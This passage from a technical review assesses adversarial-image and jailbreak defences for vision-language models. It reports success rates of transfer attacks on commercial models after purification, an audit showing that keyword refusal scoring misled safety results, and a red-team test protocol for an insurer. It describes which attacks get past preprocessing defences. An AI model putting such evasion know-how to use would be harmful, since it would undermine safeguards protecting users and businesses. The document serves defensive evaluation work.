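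| Step before the model | Jia and colleagues, six commercial models | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, GPT-4o | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, GPT-5 | Wang and colleagues, four open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 96% | 94% | 88.6% |
| JPEG | 80.3% | 90–94% | 90–96% | 70.1% |
| Resizing to 512 or 768 pixels | – | 90–92% | 94–96% | – |
| Rounding to 16 colour levels | 77.8% | – | – | – |
| Total variation minimisation | 73.7% | – | – | – |
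| Gaussian noise | – | 68% | 68% | – |
| Median filter | 60.5% | 78% | 64% | – |
| Averaging nearby pixels | – | 62% | 56% | – |
| ComDefend | 61.8% | – | – | – |
| DISCO | 58.7% | – | – | – |
| DiffPure | – | – | – | 42.7% |

The columns can't be compared because Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy use a similarity threshold of 0.3 and the other two papers use 0.5, but the pattern within each column is similar. JPEG and resizing made little difference on the commercial models. Rounding to 16 levels did slightly better, but its steps are about 17/255 wide, so a change of 16/255 often survives it. Defences that smooth or redraw the picture worked best, yet more than half of the attacks on commercial models still succeeded. DiffPure roughly halved the success rate on open models, but none of the three papers tested it in front of a commercial model.

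These results are much worse for the defender than those in most defence papers. In the SmoothShift comparison, for example, simple frequency compression restored most of LLaVA's performance. The difference is probably because transfer attacks depend less on exact pixel values than attacks tuned to one encoder do.

Test results also depend on the age of the attack. In tests by Jia and colleagues, DISCO reduced the success rate of M-Attack-v2, an earlier method, from 63.8% to 29.7%, but reduced that of their own attack by less than a third. A defence paper that tests only older attacks will therefore tend to overstate how well the defence works.

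Wang and colleagues' attack kept 48% of its original success under DiffPure, which they attribute to deeper structure in the altered images. Another recent method, MPCAttack, kept 46%, so most of their attack's lead over it comes from being stronger before purification. AdvDiffVLM, which uses a diffusion model to make its adversarial images, kept 57%, although it succeeded on only 25.5% of images without a defence. This fits the idea that a diffusion purifier tends to preserve changes made by a similar model.

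Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 adversarial images by hand to the ordinary web versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose preprocessing is unknown. They report 92% success overall. The same attack averaged only 79.3% on these models in their main test, so the selected images may have already worked well there. The result still shows that any preprocessing the providers apply doesn't reliably stop such attacks.

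The tests used mild settings, such as JPEG at a quality of 75 and a median filter over three-by-three blocks, and stronger ones might have stopped more attacks. But the results may overstate the protection, because none of the three papers describes optimising images through the defence, which would help the attacker. The papers also don't report how much each step harms answers about clean images, so a defender can't tell from them whether a stronger setting would be worth using.

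None of these papers tests random shifts or votes over several copies, which are among the more promising wrappers. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reworded the request to describe the picture, which had little effect on their attack, but they did not split the request into simpler questions or take a vote, as PDA does. SmoothShift and PDA might do better than a median filter against the strongest transfer attacks, but their evaluations did not include those attacks. Jia and colleagues tested no defences when they moved on to GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

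### An audit of keyword scoring

Poor scoring can distort a result as much as a weak attack can. Many jailbreak tests count a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I am sorry". In *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026) audited their own earlier experiments at Lomonosov Moscow State University and found that this scoring had misled them.

The experiments covered eight open models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families and three main defences:

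- A fixed safety instruction, similar to AdaShield's, came before each request.
- A reasoning instruction told the model to work through three questions about whether the request was safe, and to refuse if any answer was yes.
- A noise defence made five noisy copies of the image and took a vote on whether the replies were safe.

All three were simplified versions, so the audit does not measure the published defences behind them.

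The keyword rule treated the word "harmful", "unsafe" or "unethical" alone as a sign of refusal. Under the reasoning instruction, models had to judge whether the text requested "harmful, illegal, or unethical content". Some models wrote that the question was "not harmful, illegal, or unethical" and then answered it, so the rule counted their answers as refusals.

To measure the error, Nutfullin and colleagues examined 28,000 replies to harmless questions from MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. The rule flagged 7,532 of them, or 27%. A language model from Anthropic's Haiku family then acted as judge and labelled replies as refusals, answers or garbage. It labelled nearly all the flagged replies and about a tenth of the others. The estimated number of refusals was

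$$R = R_D + R_C + \frac{f}{n}\,A.$$

Here $R_D$ is the 31 direct system refusals that needed no judge, and $R_C$ is the number of refusals the judge found among the flagged replies. The judge also found $f$ refusals in a sample of $n = 2{,}016$ unflagged replies, and $A$ is the number of replies this sample represents. The total was about 138 refusals, or 0.52% of usable replies, and the keyword count was about 55 times as high.

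Most of the false refusals came from one defence, the reasoning instruction. The judge classed 7,376 flagged replies as ordinary answers, and 6,648 of these came from configurations with that instruction. A separate rule matched 96.2% of those 6,648 to the instruction's fixed wording. The scorer overcounted refusals more for defences that led the model to use the scorer's keywords more often, so its ranking of the defences may also be wrong.

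On harmful requests, the same error can make a defence look safer than it is, because the rule counted any reply with a refusal keyword as safe, even if the rest was harmful. When Nutfullin and colleagues used both instructions together, the safety score rose in 27 of 32 combinations of model and test set. On FigStep, for example, InternVL3.5-8B went from 88.2% to 100%. Some of these gains may be real, but the researchers had not kept the replies and could not check. AdaShield's evaluation has a similar weakness, since its prompt tells the model to reply "I am sorry" and its scorer searches for that phrase.

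Nutfullin and colleagues compared the keyword rule with the judge on 246 replies to harmful requests. Both marked 30 replies as harmful, the rule alone marked another 42, and the judge alone marked another 13. The researchers did not choose the replies at random, so the counts show that the rule both flags harmless replies and misses harmful ones, but not how often.

### Tests that did not run as described

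The audit also led Nutfullin and colleagues to exclude three of their seven planned benchmarks, with 4,180 of the 9,000 inputs:

- In MM-SafetyBench, their program had drawn the wrong text into the pictures.
- In the multimodal part of JailBreakV, images existed for only 360 of 2,000 requests, and the program had sent the rest as text without giving a warning.
- In the adversarial patch test, the program had drawn text and a random rectangle where an optimised patch should have been.

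A defence would have looked strong on the patch test because the test contained no real attack. Better scoring could not have corrected any of these results, because the models never received the intended inputs.

Another fault affected the remaining scores. Three Qwen models returned empty replies to harmless questions because the prompts were in the wrong format. The audit used corrected runs for these questions, but the safety tests had used the same wrong format. The keyword rule counted empty replies as safe, so nobody can tell how many of the safe replies were blank. The harmless questions also lacked their answer options, so Nutfullin and colleagues could not measure accuracy.

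### How reliable the judge was

The judge read only the first 1,500 characters of each reply and never received the question, so it could miss a late refusal or an answer that avoided the point. All the labels came from one model family, and Nutfullin and colleagues did not record the exact version.

The judge was also inconsistent about refusals. In 580 cases, it labelled the same reply twice, and the two labels agreed 95.3% of the time on whether the reply was a refusal. Most of this agreement came from ordinary answers, and the agreement score for refusals alone was 18.2%. These percentages imply that in 3 cases the judge called the reply a refusal both times, and in 27 cases it did so only once.

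The estimate of 138 is therefore rough. Each refusal in the sample of unflagged replies stands for about ten, so labelling ten more replies in the sample as refusals would have added about 100 to the total. Results for single combinations of model and defence are even rougher. The highest was 3.24%, but other ways of settling conflicting labels brought it as low as 0.4%.

None of this makes the keyword count credible. For 7,532 to be right, the judge would have had to mislabel nearly every true refusal as an answer. Agreement between repeated labels can't rule this out, because a judge can make the same mistake twice. The match with the instruction's wording is better evidence because it did not depend on the judge. The audit gives good reason to reject the keyword scores but only a loose estimate of the true refusal rate.

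An attacker can also optimise against a judge, so a better judge would not solve every problem. Nasr and colleagues found that automated attacks sometimes raised their score without achieving the real goal, so they checked every successful attack by hand.

### How many images a test needs

A defender with a small budget first has to decide how many images to use. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report Wilson intervals, which remain fairly accurate for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ images, the 95% interval is

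$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Suppose 6 of 30 attacked photographs fool the protected system. Then $p$ is 0.2 and $z^2/n$ is 0.128. The centre of the interval is $(0.2 + 0.064)/1.128 = 0.234$, and each end is 0.139 away, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9.5% to 37.3%. With 100 successes in 500 attempts, the observed rate would be the same but the interval would be much narrower.

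| Images | Interval if 20% of attacks succeed | Interval if none succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% to 37.3% | 0% to 11.4% |
| 100 | 13.3% to 28.9% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 500 | 16.7% to 23.7% | 0% to 0.8% |

A defense that stops all 30 attacks in a test could still let through one attack in nine. Several of CoDefend's comparisons use samples of about this size. The 56% attack success rate that remained on GPT-5 after pixel averaging came from 50 images, so its confidence interval runs from 42% to 69%.

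These intervals cover only the luck of the draw among similar images and attacks. A stronger attack could produce a rate far outside them.

Comparing two wrappers takes fewer images if both receive the same ones. The comparison then depends only on the images where their results differ. If they differ on 40 of 500 images and the new wrapper does better on 28 of those, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.7% of the time if the wrappers were equally good.

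### A protocol for a limited budget

The insurer should count an attack as successful if the model's damage grade is higher than the grade a human assessor gave the original photograph. This directly measures the outcome the insurer cares about, and it needs neither keyword matching nor a judge because the model chooses from a short list. The insurer should count refusals, errors and empty replies separately, so that a broken system is not mistaken for a safe one.

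The test can then use four sets of images:

1. **Honest photographs (500).** These serve as harmless controls and should include number plates, odometers, scanned invoices and blurred phone pictures. They measure clean performance and false alarms.
2. **Transfer attacks (500).** The insurer alters the same photographs with a recent published method, using several open encoders and a budget of 16/255. Each target picture should show a car with worse damage.
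3. **Adaptive attacks (100).** The insurer optimises some of the photographs again through a copy of its wrapper, with EOT and BPDA where they are needed.
4. **Attacks made by hand (100).** Staff who know how the wrapper works add printed estimates, stickers or pale lettering to photographs and edit the accompanying descriptions.

The insurer should run every input through the model both with and without the wrapper. If an attack rarely works on the unprotected model, its failure on the wrapped model is weak evidence that the wrapper works. The insurer should also allow as many resubmissions as a real customer would get, and count an attack as successful if any attempt works.

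These sets contain 1,200 inputs. One round, in which each input is tested with and without the wrapper, takes 2,400 calls if the wrapper makes one call per answer and 13,200 if it makes ten. Three rounds are worth running because commercial models can give different replies to the same request. At the Claude Opus 5.5 price for 1000-by-1000-pixel photographs, the images for three rounds would cost about $37 with the first wrapper and $205 with the second, excluding resubmissions and text. The extra rounds show how much the replies vary, but the sample still contains only 500 different honest photographs.

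Making the attacks takes more resources than testing them. Wang and colleagues needed 109 seconds per image on an A100, so 500 transfer attacks would take about 15 hours. If the adaptive attack averages over ten random choices at each step, 100 images could take another 30 hours, plus the time to run the wrapper itself. This extra time is the main reason for making the adaptive set smaller.

Results on honest photographs deserve as much attention as results on attacked ones. If a detector flags 25 of 500 honest photographs, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate is 3.4% to 7.3%. At those rates, the insurer's 9,900 honest claims would produce about 340 to 720 false alarms. The insurer should set any threshold on different photographs from those it uses to measure the false-alarm rate.

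The insurer should time each answer as well as count the calls. In the Moscow experiments, the defence that used five noisy copies took 5.5 to 12.8 times as long as no defence. The insurer should also save every image as sent, the full prompt, the model's version and the complete reply. With these records, it can check that each attack reached the model as intended, rescore the replies if the first scoring method proves faulty, and repeat the test when the provider releases a new model.
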